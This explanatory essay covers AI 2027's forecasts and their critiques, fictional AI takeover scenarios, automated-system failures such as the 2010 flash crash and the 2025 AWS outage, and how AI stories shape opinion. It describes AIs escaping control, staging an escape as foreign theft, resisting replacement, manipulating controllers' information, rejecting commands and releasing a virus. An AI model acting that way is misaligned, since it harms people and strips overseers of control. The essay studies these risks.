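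One model used a measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI. METR ranks programming tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and finds the longest that AI can complete with a given reliability. This length, the "time horizon", doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and then about every four months. The authors gave considerable weight to the possibility that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes four months, the total is:

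*4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months*

If each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. This happens after 27 months if each doubling takes 15% less time, and after 80 months if each takes 5% less. Lifland told the AXRP podcast that the original 10% was a crude choice that seemed roughly reasonable.

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the physicist who blogs as titotal objected that past data gave little support for this model's accelerating curve, and that the curve leads to much the same date almost wherever it starts. The second objection is easy to check. On the 10% curve, a thousandfold increase in the time horizon takes 26 months and a ten-thousandfold increase takes 30. With steady four-month doublings, the same increases would take 40 and 53 months. The accelerating curve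 therefore makes the forecast date depend very little on how good AI has to become, which ought to be one of the most important questions.

The forecasters accepted part of the criticism. In July 2025 they made the model's median forecast a year and a half later, and in December they replaced a graph whose curve had not come from the model. Lifland also describes a more basic error. If AI makes researchers twice as fast, discoveries do not keep coming twice as fast, because the easy ones run out. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote of "huge weaknesses" in relying on time horizons, and by August 2026 they had begun using other measures, such as how much AI speeds up programmers.

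AI 2027 forecasts the time from automated programming to superintelligence by estimating how long people would need for each stage without AI, then dividing by how much AI would speed up the work. For example, three years of human work at five times the speed takes about seven months. Surveys of researchers informed the speed-up estimates, but the human-only times were closer to guesses.

No comparable model supports the misalignment. According to Lifland, the authors already expected it when they started, and they worked out Agent-4's goals on a whiteboard. He recalls putting the probability of those particular goals at 10% or 20%. The treaty is supported by an argument but no data, and the biological weapon is one method picked from many. The story's account of AI systems getting better at their work is therefore much better supported than its account of how they deal with one another or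 turn on people.

### The score so far

The AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). The last row of the table comes from its November 2026 update.

| Prediction | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 85% on a standard programming benchmark by mid-2025 | 74.5%, rising to 81% by the end of the year | Late |
| Leading company's annual revenue reaches $18 billion | OpenAI reached about $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
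| Leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI, in October | Four months late |
| Programming agents take off in 2025, personal assistants do not | Both correct | On time |
| OpenBrain leads American rivals by 3 to 9 months | A lead of 0 to 2 months | Wrong |
| AI speeds up AI progress during 2026 | About 1.7 times the historical pace in November | Five months early |

Overall, they judged that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, events due 21 to 33 months after publication would take 32 to 51 months, which moves the arrival of superintelligence from the end of 2027 to the middle of 2029. The 65% depends on how they averaged. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about compute, and counting all 15 equally gives a median of 84%. Some other predictions were too vague to be proved wrong. For example, one reader asked what "frequently"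 meant in a prediction about how often companies update their models.

Over the following months, the forecasts moved back towards the story's timeline. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. On 5 November, METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate. METR said it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI.

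In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used this to calculate the 1.7 in the table. They all now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. In the story, the first happens in August 2027 and the second in December 2027.

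Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' own formal model had put the chance of an acceleration this large by November below 4%. The 2025 story relied on a faulty model of how AI speeds up research, yet its forecast was closer to what happened than the corrected model's. This is partly luck, but it also suggests that correcting the error left the newer model too conservative in some other respect. They look for the cause but reach no firm conclusion.

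Others accept the direction of the update but not its size. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report, and quotes a sceptic who finds it "missing too much". METR also depends on the company for access. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the calculation behind the last row of the table, the row that has changed the most minds.

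### Why a good score does not confirm the ending

The two endings of AI 2027 share the same events up to October 2027. A reader who gives the race ending a 70% chance and the slowdown ending 30% should therefore keep those odds even if every shared event happens exactly as written. Those events would fit equally well with a third ending in which Agent-4 was never misaligned and did as it was told.

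Speed has some effect on the outcome, because faster progress leaves less time to find and correct a dangerous goal. But judging which ending is more likely requires evidence about what AI systems want and whether people can find out. The scenario has hardly been tested on this. Its authors admit that one relevant passage, on how companies train models to follow a written set of goals and rules, was already true when they published it. AI 2027 also predicted that no model in real use would behave as badly as a few had in 2023 and 2024. A few months later Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began calling itself "MechaHitler". The authors are unsure whether this counts against the prediction, because users had partly provoked it.

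The table's wrong prediction, that a single company would lead, matters more to the endings than the late ones. The writers chose one leader because OpenAI seemed well ahead in early 2024. The race looked closer by the time they published, but changing this would have affected every later chapter. Lifland thinks several evenly matched companies might race more recklessly, but they and their AIs could also keep one another in check. Agent-4's decision to stay put would be riskier in a close race, since the government might prefer a competitor's system.

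*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026), a follow-up to *AI 2027*, gives OpenBrain two American rivals only a month behind. Lifland says that an AI in this version stages its own escape to look like theft by China. A reader's comment on *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* says its treaty limits one AI to 25% of the resources of space and another to 50%, with the rest going through human institutions. If so, people get a share of the resources in this scenario, and the largest change to the starting conditions was the number of companies.

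### Sable, Agent 002 and Carbon Zero

Other recent scenarios differ on where an AI would get its compute. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell the story of Sable, a system that a company called Galvanic sets to work on mathematics problems overnight. Unlike Agent-4, Sable escapes. It makes money, pays and manipulates people to work for it, and tries to stop anyone from building a rival superintelligence. It releases an engineered virus that causes cancer, and the survivors give AI more and more processors in the hope of treatments.

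In this story, Sable acts against a rival AI before the rival exists. It has good reason to fear one, because a rival could outcompete it in a way that people can't. That makes ordinary competition between developers dangerous, because each new training run gives an escaped system a motive to act early. People would see a disease and a series of failed projects at AI companies, rather than a war between machines.

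Yudkowsky warned in 2007 against generalising from fiction, and he and Soares do not present Sable as a prediction. They argue that an ending can be predictable even when the path to it is not. For example, a beginner will lose to a chess grandmaster, though nobody can say by which moves. This answers the objection that a detailed plot is improbable, but they still have to argue separately that people are in the beginner's position. Unlike the beginner, people could also refuse to let the AI be built.

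In *Agent 002*, by the Polish economist Jakub Growiec (2025), the AI tells the story. Agent 002, made by a company called Misanthropic, goes on sale on 24 December 2028. It distrusts competing agents because they probably have different preferences and might kill it. Then it learns that the company is training Agent 003 and will one day wipe Agent 002's disks and give all its computing resources to the successor. Growiec's 2025 stories also involve rival national AIs, but Agent 002 is most afraid of the successor its own maker is training.

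Agent 002 complains that people can't imagine a mind unlike their own, yet it is resentful, vain and afraid, much like a person about to lose their job. These emotions make the story readable but somewhat misleading, since Agent 002 itself lists Omohundro's instrumental goals, and none of them requires fear. The portrayal of Agent-4 in *AI 2027* is less moving but probably a better guide to what to look for. Individual copies of Agent-4 don't mind being shut down, which happens to them all the time, but the group protects itself because it gets more done that way.

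In Craig Stanfill's novel *Carbon Zero* (2026), an escaped agent captures other agents. This solves a problem Lifland raises, that an AI that escapes leaves most of the processors behind, because whoever controls a working agent can also use the hardware it runs on.

### Are scenarios worth writing?

AI 2027 defends detailed scenarios mainly on the grounds that they can be wrong in ways people can check. Readers can look up whether a company's revenue reached $18 billion, while a warning that AI may bring disruption is too vague to test. Being specific also exposes gaps in an argument. The team tried to write a good ending in which making AI safe took longer than a few months, but could not find political assumptions for it that they believed. This may reflect the limits of a small group of writers, but it is more useful to know than that international agreement is difficult.

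Lifland also told AXRP that a story has the advantage of feeling more real to readers than an abstract argument. This is also the main complaint against the method, since a path that feels real draws attention away from the many others. A scenario can also understate how eventful the future will be. Lifland gives the example of a dramatic event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome will leave it out every time, although the chance that it happens at least once in two years is about 52%. He thinks AI 2027 should perhaps have included more surprises, but critics could easily have attacked each one.

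They have responded in several ways to the charge of promoting a single path. They wrote the second ending partly to avoid seeming too certain, offered prizes for competing scenarios, and added a note in November 2025 saying that they did not know when such AI would arrive. In July 2026 they published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which sets out what they recommend. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), it calls for a verified slowdown by the United States and China, so that development takes perhaps a decade instead of a year.

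These replies help, but the two endings describe much the same future with different outcomes. Both have one dominant American company, superintelligence within months of the vote, zones full of robots and a treaty that the AIs wrote for themselves. Less dramatic failures hardly appear. In the race ending, people stop listening to warnings partly because earlier fears, including fears of sudden stock-market crashes, never came true. But such a crash had already happened in May 2010, when ordinary trading programs helped to wipe out and then restore hundreds of billions of dollars in American share value within about half an hour.

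## Breakdowns in which no machine wanted anything: markets, cloud services and power grids

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 began with one large, legal order. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the agencies that regulate American futures and shares. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The sale was meant to protect the fund if the shares it held lost value.

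The program was set to sell, each minute, 9% of the market's trading volume in the previous minute, whatever the price. It sold 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. For an earlier sale of this size, the fund had used human traders as well as programs that took price and time into account, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

The 9% rule works if heavy trading means there are plenty of buyers, which was not the case on 6 May. Many of the early buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade in fractions of a second and hold very little at any moment. They soon sold the contracts on, which increased trading volume, and the fund's program sped up in response. Marron (2010), in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash*, blames this loop for the crash.

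A made-up example shows how much the reselling matters. Suppose that other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells changes hands five times in the next minute. Volume levels off at about 18,000 a minute, of which the program sells about 1,600. If each contract instead changes hands more than about eleven times (1 ÷ 0.09), volume and selling both keep growing until the program has nothing left to sell.

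### Five seconds without trading

According to *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a summary of the official report in the trade journal FOW, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts in the worst moments, between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27. This was about half of the total volume, but they added only about 200 contracts to their holdings. They were mostly passing the same contracts back and forth. Standing orders to buy, worth $6 billion that morning, had shrunk to $58 million.

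At 2:45:28 a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused the E-Mini market for five seconds, because the next trade would have moved the price by more than six index points. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but could not trade. Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2010) found in *The Flash Crash* that the price had fallen by about 5% in 13 minutes. It then rose by 6.4% in just over 20 minutes, almost to where it had started.

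CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the pause gave buyers time to return. It has an interest in saying so, but the trading records support it. The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, and it sold the other 40,000 or so by 2:51, while prices were rising. Kirilenko and colleagues show that longer-term investors who were selling sold more during the recovery than during the fall. This time, enough longer-term buyers had arrived to match them.

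Kirilenko and colleagues also found that the high-frequency traders behaved much as they had on the three previous days. Their programs made the fall worse but did not start it, and none of them had to malfunction for this to happen.

Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that the official explanation did not convince everyone in the business. In 2016 the British trader Navinder Sarao pleaded guilty to manipulating the E-Mini market with orders he intended to cancel, and American authorities said that his orders had contributed to the imbalance on the day of the crash. That does not mean he wanted a crash.

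The pause did not protect individual shares. As prices swung sharply, many firms' trading programs shut themselves down so that staff could check whether the prices were real. This was prudent for each firm, but so many stopped trading at once that some shares had almost no buyers left. A few trades went through at a penny or at $100,000, because some firms had posted prices that they never expected anyone to accept. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at least 60% above or below the 2:40 price, so someone whose shares had sold automatically at half price had to bear the loss.

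### An address book with an empty page

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computers and software to other companies. In October 2025, two copies of an AWS maintenance program called the Enactor cut off access to DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services rely. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, which translates a name into the numerical addresses of machines. A program called the Planner regularly draws up a new plan of these addresses. Three copies of the Enactor apply the plans from separate locations, so that the work can continue if one copy fails.

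AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the sequence:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force, then started updating the addresses. Unusual delays held it up.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address for Northern Virginia and replaced the new plan with its old one. It did not check again.
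4. The second Enactor started a routine clean-up that deleted very old plans, including the one that had just come into force. This removed every machine listed under the main address.
5. The deletion also left the records in an inconsistent state, which prevented all the Enactors from making further updates.

Programmers call this a race condition, because the outcome depends on which process acts first. Checking the plan's age again at the moment of writing would probably have prevented the failure. The empty record appeared at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October. Engineers took 50 minutes to find the problem and had repaired the records by 2:25 a.m.

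### Why the recovery took all night

The outage nevertheless lasted until 2:20 the next afternoon. The AWS system that manages physical servers can start new work on a server only if it holds a "lease" on it, which it must renew regularly. The renewals depended on DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring for more than two hours when the database came back. The system then tried to renew a huge number of them at once, and attempts timed out before it could complete them.

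A queue can fill with expired requests until no useful work gets done. For example, an office that handles 1,000 requests a minute might receive 50,000 at once, each of which expires after ten minutes. It handles 10,000 in time, and the senders of the other 40,000 submit them again. But the office first works through the expired copies, which takes 40 minutes, and by then the new copies have expired too. The staff can work at full speed forever without finishing another useful request. The AWS queue collapsed without any competition, unlike the queue in Anthropic's crowding experiment, which AI agents flooded to get ahead of one another.

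AWS had no established procedure for this. After trying several remedies, engineers limited incoming work at 4:14 a.m. and restarted selected machines to empty their queues. The leases were back by 5:28, but then a backlog of network settings built up. Some new servers went into service before their settings had arrived, so they failed automatic health checks although nothing was wrong with them. The checking system repeatedly removed capacity and put it back until engineers turned off part of the automation at 9:36.

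Callers to companies that used AWS's call-centre service heard busy tones or silence. AWS customers could not open support cases for almost three hours. AWS had designed the support site to keep working if the system that supplied account details failed to respond, but the system returned incorrect responses, which locked out legitimate users. AWS later disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix them.

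### Three dips in a minute

Northern Virginia also has the world's largest concentration of data centres. On 10 July 2024, their demand on the power grid fell by about 1,500 megawatts in less than a minute and a half, with most of the drop occurring at the same instant. The *Incident Review* from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, gives the details.

At about 7 p.m., a device that protects a high-voltage line from lightning failed and caused a short circuit. Automatic switches disconnected the line and then tried three times from each end to reconnect it. This is standard practice because many faults clear by themselves, but this one did not. The voltage nearby dipped six times in 82 seconds, each time for less than a tenth of a second.

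Some data centres have equipment that counts such dips. Typically, after three within a minute, it switches the whole building to backup power until somebody reconnects it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 megawatts of demand dropped off the grid at that moment and stayed off for hours.

A grid that suddenly loses customers has too much power because its power stations are still producing for them. Frequency and voltage rise, which can damage equipment or cause further disconnections. In this case the rise was small. Operators switched off devices that support the voltage, and the frequency returned to normal in about four minutes.

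A much larger case followed at 7:56 a.m. on 22 July 2026. According to the preliminary findings in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a cable had pulled loose from a high-voltage line, apparently because badly tightened bolts had made a joint overheat. Data centres using nearly 3,000 megawatts switched to backup power. This raised the voltage, which caused about 1,000 megawatts more of demand to leave the grid. As in the stock market, the response to a disturbance had made it larger. Overall, the grid lost about 3,800 megawatts of demand, nearly 4% of the total in PJM's region and the largest such loss PJM had ever experienced.

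PJM told power stations to produce less and regained the balance within nine minutes, and the data centres reconnected within half an hour. *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports flickering lights and strange noises from refrigerators and air conditioners in northern Virginia. These harms are small compared with the higher electricity bills that data centres have caused, but the losses of demand are getting larger as the data centres grow.

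In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia argues that no single setting was wrong. He designs data-centre power systems at AWS but was giving his own views. Switching to batteries costs a data centre almost nothing, while losing power to its servers is very expensive, so cautious settings make sense. But companies copied the same designs from site to site, and nobody coordinated them with the way power lines reconnect. Savalia wants data centres to give up schemes that count dips, and utilities to publish their reconnection sequences so that engineers can allow for them.

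Nobody was clearly responsible for the combination. According to PJM, NERC's reliability standards did not cover data centres at the time of the 2026 event. Six days before the event, federal regulators had ordered NERC to submit a first set of rules by the end of the year. Those rules will not specify how large a dip a data centre must tolerate. PJM expects that requirement in 2027.

### Normal accidents

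The sociologist Charles Perrow offered a general explanation in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of a study of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. He called serious accidents "normal" in certain systems because the structure of those systems will eventually cause them, however careful the staff are. Such accidents can still be rare.

Such a system has complex interactions, so its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't readily see. It is also tightly coupled, so one event quickly leads to the next and leaves little room to intervene. A university has complex interactions but is loosely coupled, since a problem in one department can wait a few days. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly easy to understand. The AWS service and the stock market both had complex interactions and tight coupling.

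Perrow saw a dilemma in managing such systems, because tight coupling calls for strict procedures that staff can follow at once, while complexity calls for people on the spot who are free to improvise. AWS's engineers faced this dilemma when they had to rescue a collapsing queue quickly without a procedure. Perrow also warned that safety devices add new interactions. AWS ran three Enactors for reliability, and the race condition needed at least two. Other safety devices included the counters in Virginia, which protected servers, and the automatic shutdowns on Wall Street, which protected trading firms.

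Perrow classed power grids, like dams, as tightly coupled but mostly predictable. That classification probably needs revising for northern Virginia, where grid operators did not know about settings inside private buildings that could remove a large part of demand.

Critics often complain that Perrow's theory can explain almost any accident afterwards but gives little help in preventing one. One more check would have stopped the AWS outage, so it is odd to call it inevitable. Perrow's defenders can answer that some other hidden interaction would eventually have caused a different outage. Both claims can be true, but it is more useful to an engineer to know that one more check would have stopped this outage.

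### Accidents as missing constraints

The engineer Nancy Leveson developed a rival approach that treats safety as a problem of control. An accident happens when nothing keeps a system within safe limits, which is possible even if every part works as designed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to AI.

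In Leveson's scheme, a controller (a person or a program) sends commands to a process and receives information back. It chooses commands using a model of the process, which may be wrong or out of date. A command can cause harm if the controller gives it when it should not, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time or keeps it in force for the wrong length of time. The delayed Enactor gave a command too late, while the counters in Virginia kept data centres off the grid too long. The same analysis shows which constraint was missing:

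| Program or device | What it responded to | Actual situation | Missing constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund's selling program | High trading volume | Few lasting buyers | A limit on price or speed |
| Delayed Enactor | An earlier check that its plan was the newest | A newer plan was in force | A second check before writing |
| AWS health checks | Failed tests on new servers | Servers working, network settings late | A limit on how much capacity to remove |
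| Data centres' counters | Three dips in a minute | One faulty line trying to reconnect | Settings agreed with the utility |

Leveson also warns against correcting only the event that set off an accident. The triggers in Virginia were a failed lightning arrester in 2024 and apparently loose bolts in 2026. Tightening bolts would be worthwhile, but a branch falling on a line could still disconnect thousands of megawatts from the grid.

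Barrett and colleagues list ways a human controller of an AI can fail. The AI may act faster than people can respond, or people may misjudge its abilities or goals. They may also know they should shut it down but be unwilling to because a business or public service depends on it. In other cases, the AI receives a correct command but does not carry it out.

The framework helps identify possible failures but does not estimate their likelihood. Barrett and colleagues try it on an invented case in which an intelligence agency uses AI to search chat messages for bomb threats. They leave out interactions between several AI agents, including collusion. The market, cloud and grid failures all arose from interactions between automatic systems, so the list needs extending to cover similar failures among AI systems.

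### What the stories leave out

Novelists tend to give each machine its own character, which hides the danger of identical machines. Suppose that 100 data centres each disconnect by mistake in one out of every 100 disturbances. If their mistakes are unrelated, about one disconnects in each disturbance, which hardly affects the grid. If they all have the same settings, all 100 disconnect in one disturbance and none do in the other 99. The average is the same, but losing all 100 at once may cause a blackout. Colossus and Guardian could have been dangerous without communicating if both had run the same faulty warning software.

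Fictional machines are also very well informed. Colossus discovers a secret plan to disable its warheads, while the Enactor that disrupted AWS did not detect that its plan was out of date. Stories also usually include someone to confront, such as Forbin in *Colossus* or Ryan in *Avogadro Corp*. In Virginia, the utility owned the switches and many other companies owned the counters, so it would have been hard to know which company to confront.

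Repair also gets little attention in these stories, perhaps because work such as clearing a queue is hard to make dramatic. "Autofac" is a partial exception, since the settlers search a ruined factory for usable machinery. But how much people suffer depends largely on how long repairs take. AWS's customers spent far longer waiting for its other systems to recover than they spent without its database.

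### If something had resisted repair

None of these failures became a catastrophe, and an obvious reason is that nothing resisted repair. The selling program did not bypass the exchange's pause, and the Enactors stayed off once AWS disabled them. A sceptic can fairly say that such events are therefore poor evidence about misaligned AI, which is supposedly dangerous because it would oppose the people trying to correct it.

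A fault would be harder to find in a system that resisted its operators. AWS's engineers took 50 minutes to find one, even though nobody was falsifying their records. Barrett and colleagues describe an AI that manipulates the information its controllers receive, and another that rejects their commands by treating them as impostors. AWS's support site accidentally did something close to the latter when it locked out its own customers.

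Resistance could also stop a repair from ever finishing. Suppose 10,000 servers are down and engineers can restore 500 an hour. Without opposition, they finish in 20 hours. If something disables 10% of the restored servers every hour, progress stalls at about 5,000, because the engineers are then losing servers as fast as they restore them. They would have to work faster or disconnect everything at once, and disconnecting everything may cut off the customers they are trying to help.

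The AI agents that fought over a shared server in 2026 behaved a little like this towards one another, though people could still have stopped them all. A hostile system would itself need electricity, working networks and probably the same databases as everyone else, so a failure it caused could disable it too.

People might also struggle to tell whether an AI has a good reason to resist a command. Barrett and colleagues include the case of an AI that ignores a command because obeying would be dangerous. NERC warns that data centres could destabilise the grid again if they all reconnect without coordination. If an operator told them to reconnect immediately and an AI refused, the operator would have only minutes to decide whether it was protecting the grid or had its own reasons for staying on backup power.

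The sceptic's point has another limit. Even when nothing resists the repair of a failed system, the harm is contained only if the repair is quick enough. If a hospital has generator fuel for 48 hours and the grid takes 72 hours to repair, its patients are in danger whether or not anything tried to keep the power off.

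## How the stories affect the public, policy and AI models

Failures like the AWS outage seldom become films. *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), a report by the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, lists the robustness of digital infrastructure among the problems that are hard to turn into a compelling story. The report drew on four workshops where more than 150 scientists, scholars, journalists, officials and others discussed how the English-speaking West imagines AI. Participants attributed the narrow range of stories partly to money, since studios prefer to finance films that resemble earlier hits, and partly to storytelling, since plots need conflict and films need characters with bodies. The Terminator is the most common image of intelligent machines in Britain, while in Japan it is Doraemon, a chubby blue robot cat.

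### What the public has picked up

Cave and Dihal examined 300 fictional and non-fictional works for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019). They found four hopes, each with a matching fear. Whether people feel the hope or the fear depends largely on whether they control the technology. Someone who hopes for a life without work, for example, may fear becoming redundant. For *Scary Robots* (2019), Cave, Coughlan and Dihal then asked a representative sample of 1,078 people in the United Kingdom about all eight hopes and fears.

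| AI might... | Had heard this | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| make people over-reliant and replace them | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 48% |
| let computers become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| strengthen the armed forces | 30% | 34% | 42% |
| become better company than people | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| let people live forever | 19% | 21% | 19% |
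| become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 18% |
| make people more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |

More people had heard about and worried about machines replacing them than machines overpowering them, so their fears were closer to *Accelerando* than to *The Terminator*. The third row also covers more than rebellion, because a computer could become more powerful than people without turning against anyone. About 62% felt unable to influence how AI develops, and one respondent asked, "Who is going to ask me?"

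A quarter of those who described AI in their own words mentioned robots, but only 14 respondents mentioned fiction. Six of the 14 named the film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, perhaps because of its title. Fiction may still have influenced more respondents than this, since people often forget where they got an idea. The survey also predates ChatGPT, and many people now know AI from experience as well as from films.

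Studies of how fiction affects opinion have had mixed results. Researchers writing for Good Authority, a political science website, report that stories about killer robots had no significant effect on Americans' overall opinion of autonomous weapons, but a strong effect on science fiction fans. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) found that people who followed technology news were more likely to describe AI as social progress, and also more likely to describe it as a Pandora's box. Science fiction doesn't always make people more fearful. *Who thinks we'll be uploading minds on terraformed planets?* (Brewer and Cuddy, 2025), a survey of 1,015 Americans, found that those who watched more science fiction were more favourable to copying minds onto computers, though people who like such ideas may simply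 choose to watch more of it. A Hungarian review of the research, *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction* (2026), concludes that the effects are complex and depend heavily on context.

Even if stories mainly affect people who are already immersed in them, their influence could be large, because many AI researchers and technology executives are science fiction fans. A story can also have a large effect by influencing one powerful viewer, such as the president.

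### A film and a presidential directive

In the film *WarGames* (1983), a teenager looking for new computer games dials into a military computer and starts what he thinks is a simulation of nuclear war. The computer controls America's missiles because the military no longer trusts human crews to launch them, and it cannot tell the game from a real attack. It stops trying to launch the missiles after it plays noughts and crosses against itself and learns that some games have no winner.

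The journalist Fred Kaplan describes what happened next in *Dark Territory* (2016). President Reagan watched the film at Camp David on 4 June 1983. A few days later, at a White House meeting about missiles and arms talks, he described the plot and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like that could really happen. Vessey reported a week later that the problem was much worse than the president thought. After fifteen months of work by officials, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 on 17 September 1984. It set a national policy for protecting government computers and gave the National Security Agency a leading role. Many in Congress disliked giving an intelligence agency so much say over civilian systems, and a 1987 law gave most of that responsibility to a civilian body.

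The directive dealt with the break-in but not with the machine in charge of the missiles, which is the more frightening half of the film. The break-in was also the half that an expert had checked. While writing the script, Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes asked Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, whether an outsider could plausibly reach such a computer by telephone, and he said yes. Ware had warned about the weakness of shared computers in a 1967 paper. The paper had apparently never reached the president, who got the warning from the film 16 years later.

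Reagan used the film well by treating it as a reason to ask a question, which somebody who could examine real computers then answered. This fits Wei Dai's view that fiction can supply insight but not evidence. However, it is only one case, famous because the film had an effect, and there is no comparable record of films that presidents watched and forgot. That summer, a group of young hackers from Milwaukee also broke into real computers, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, and those break-ins might have prompted some kind of policy even without the film.

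### The missing owners

Critics of these stories think they have mostly led people to ask the wrong question. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang, in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), starts from Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and covers the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang points out that technology companies already pursue growth like this and try to destroy their competitors. People inside a company can ask whether its goal is good, but the market doesn't reward them for it. He concludes that Silicon Valley has "unconsciously created a devil in their own image", and he worries much more about the power of Google, Facebook and Amazon than about such an AI.

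In an interview for Scientific American's *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, the historian Jill Lepore says that robot stories skip the part she cares about, which is how the robots got so much power and who gave it to them. In the "artificial state" that her book *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (2026) is named after, machines owned by corporations govern people without their consent. She sees local campaigns against data centres as a sign that people are starting to resist.

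In *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ed Finn, who runs a centre for science and the imagination at Arizona State University, criticises how the industry uses the stories. He says AI's advocates contradict themselves. They call the technology extremely dangerous but insist on building it as fast as possible, and they call it ungovernable but propose to regulate it themselves. Portraying AI as destined to rebel makes all this look inevitable, when it results from decisions that people could change.

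Scott Alexander replies to Chiang in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He notes that fusion power stations would work much as stars do, but nobody takes the likeness as proof that engineers will never build such stations. He also disputes Chiang's account of the history, since Bostrom and Yudkowsky developed the argument about dangerous AI well before Silicon Valley's billionaires took an interest.

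Chiang shows that companies can behave like the imagined AI, but Alexander is right that this doesn't mean AI can't. The comparison even gives some reason for worry. Lepore, summarising Chiang, says there is no particular reason to expect robots to act this way, except that the people who program them run corporations that do. This exception is large because such corporations build nearly all of the most capable systems.

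The critics have a stronger case when they argue that the stories leave out the AI's owners, though this isn't true of some stories. *Colossus* shows a president handing over the missiles, and *Avogadro Corp* names the programmer and the deadline that frightened him. The criticism fits *The Matrix* and the *Terminator* films better, and these are the stories most people know. News reports can have the same fault. In headlines about the ROME incident, an AI agent "hijacked" processors or "freed itself", with no mention of the team that had set up the training and given the agent its tools.

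Critics also say that talk of catastrophe distracts from harms that AI already causes. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in 2025 in three experiments with more than 10,000 people. Headlines about existential risk made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation, and the immediate harms remained the greater concern. The experiments measured opinions after a few headlines, so they can't rule out that governments with limited time or newspapers with limited space neglect one subject for the other.

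### What frightening stories have been good for

The best reply to the critics is that fiction got people to discuss a neglected risk. The Royal Society grants that stories can show people alternative futures and start a debate about them, and it considers controlling public narratives neither achievable nor desirable. *WarGames* prompted such a debate about computer security. More recently, Vice-President JD Vance said that he had read *AI 2027*, and few technical papers on the same subject could reach a reader in such a senior position.

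But the same stories can distort the debate they start. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, recalls in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that every early article about its work "had a Terminator in it". The picture attracted readers to the subject but led them to think of malicious machines, when the institute wanted to discuss machines without malice. People who worry about competition between indifferent systems have had to start by explaining that they don't mean malicious ones.

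### When the audience is a model

Language models also learn from these stories. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text, including novels, film summaries and research papers about AI systems that lie, seize resources or resist shutdown. To predict such text well, it has to learn what a character described as an AI is likely to do. Developers then use post-training to turn the model into an assistant and tell it that it is an AI. In situations that post-training didn't cover, the model may act the way it learned AI characters act. This happens in Gwern's 2022 story, where an AI called HQU reads about Clippy and begins to act as Clippy would.

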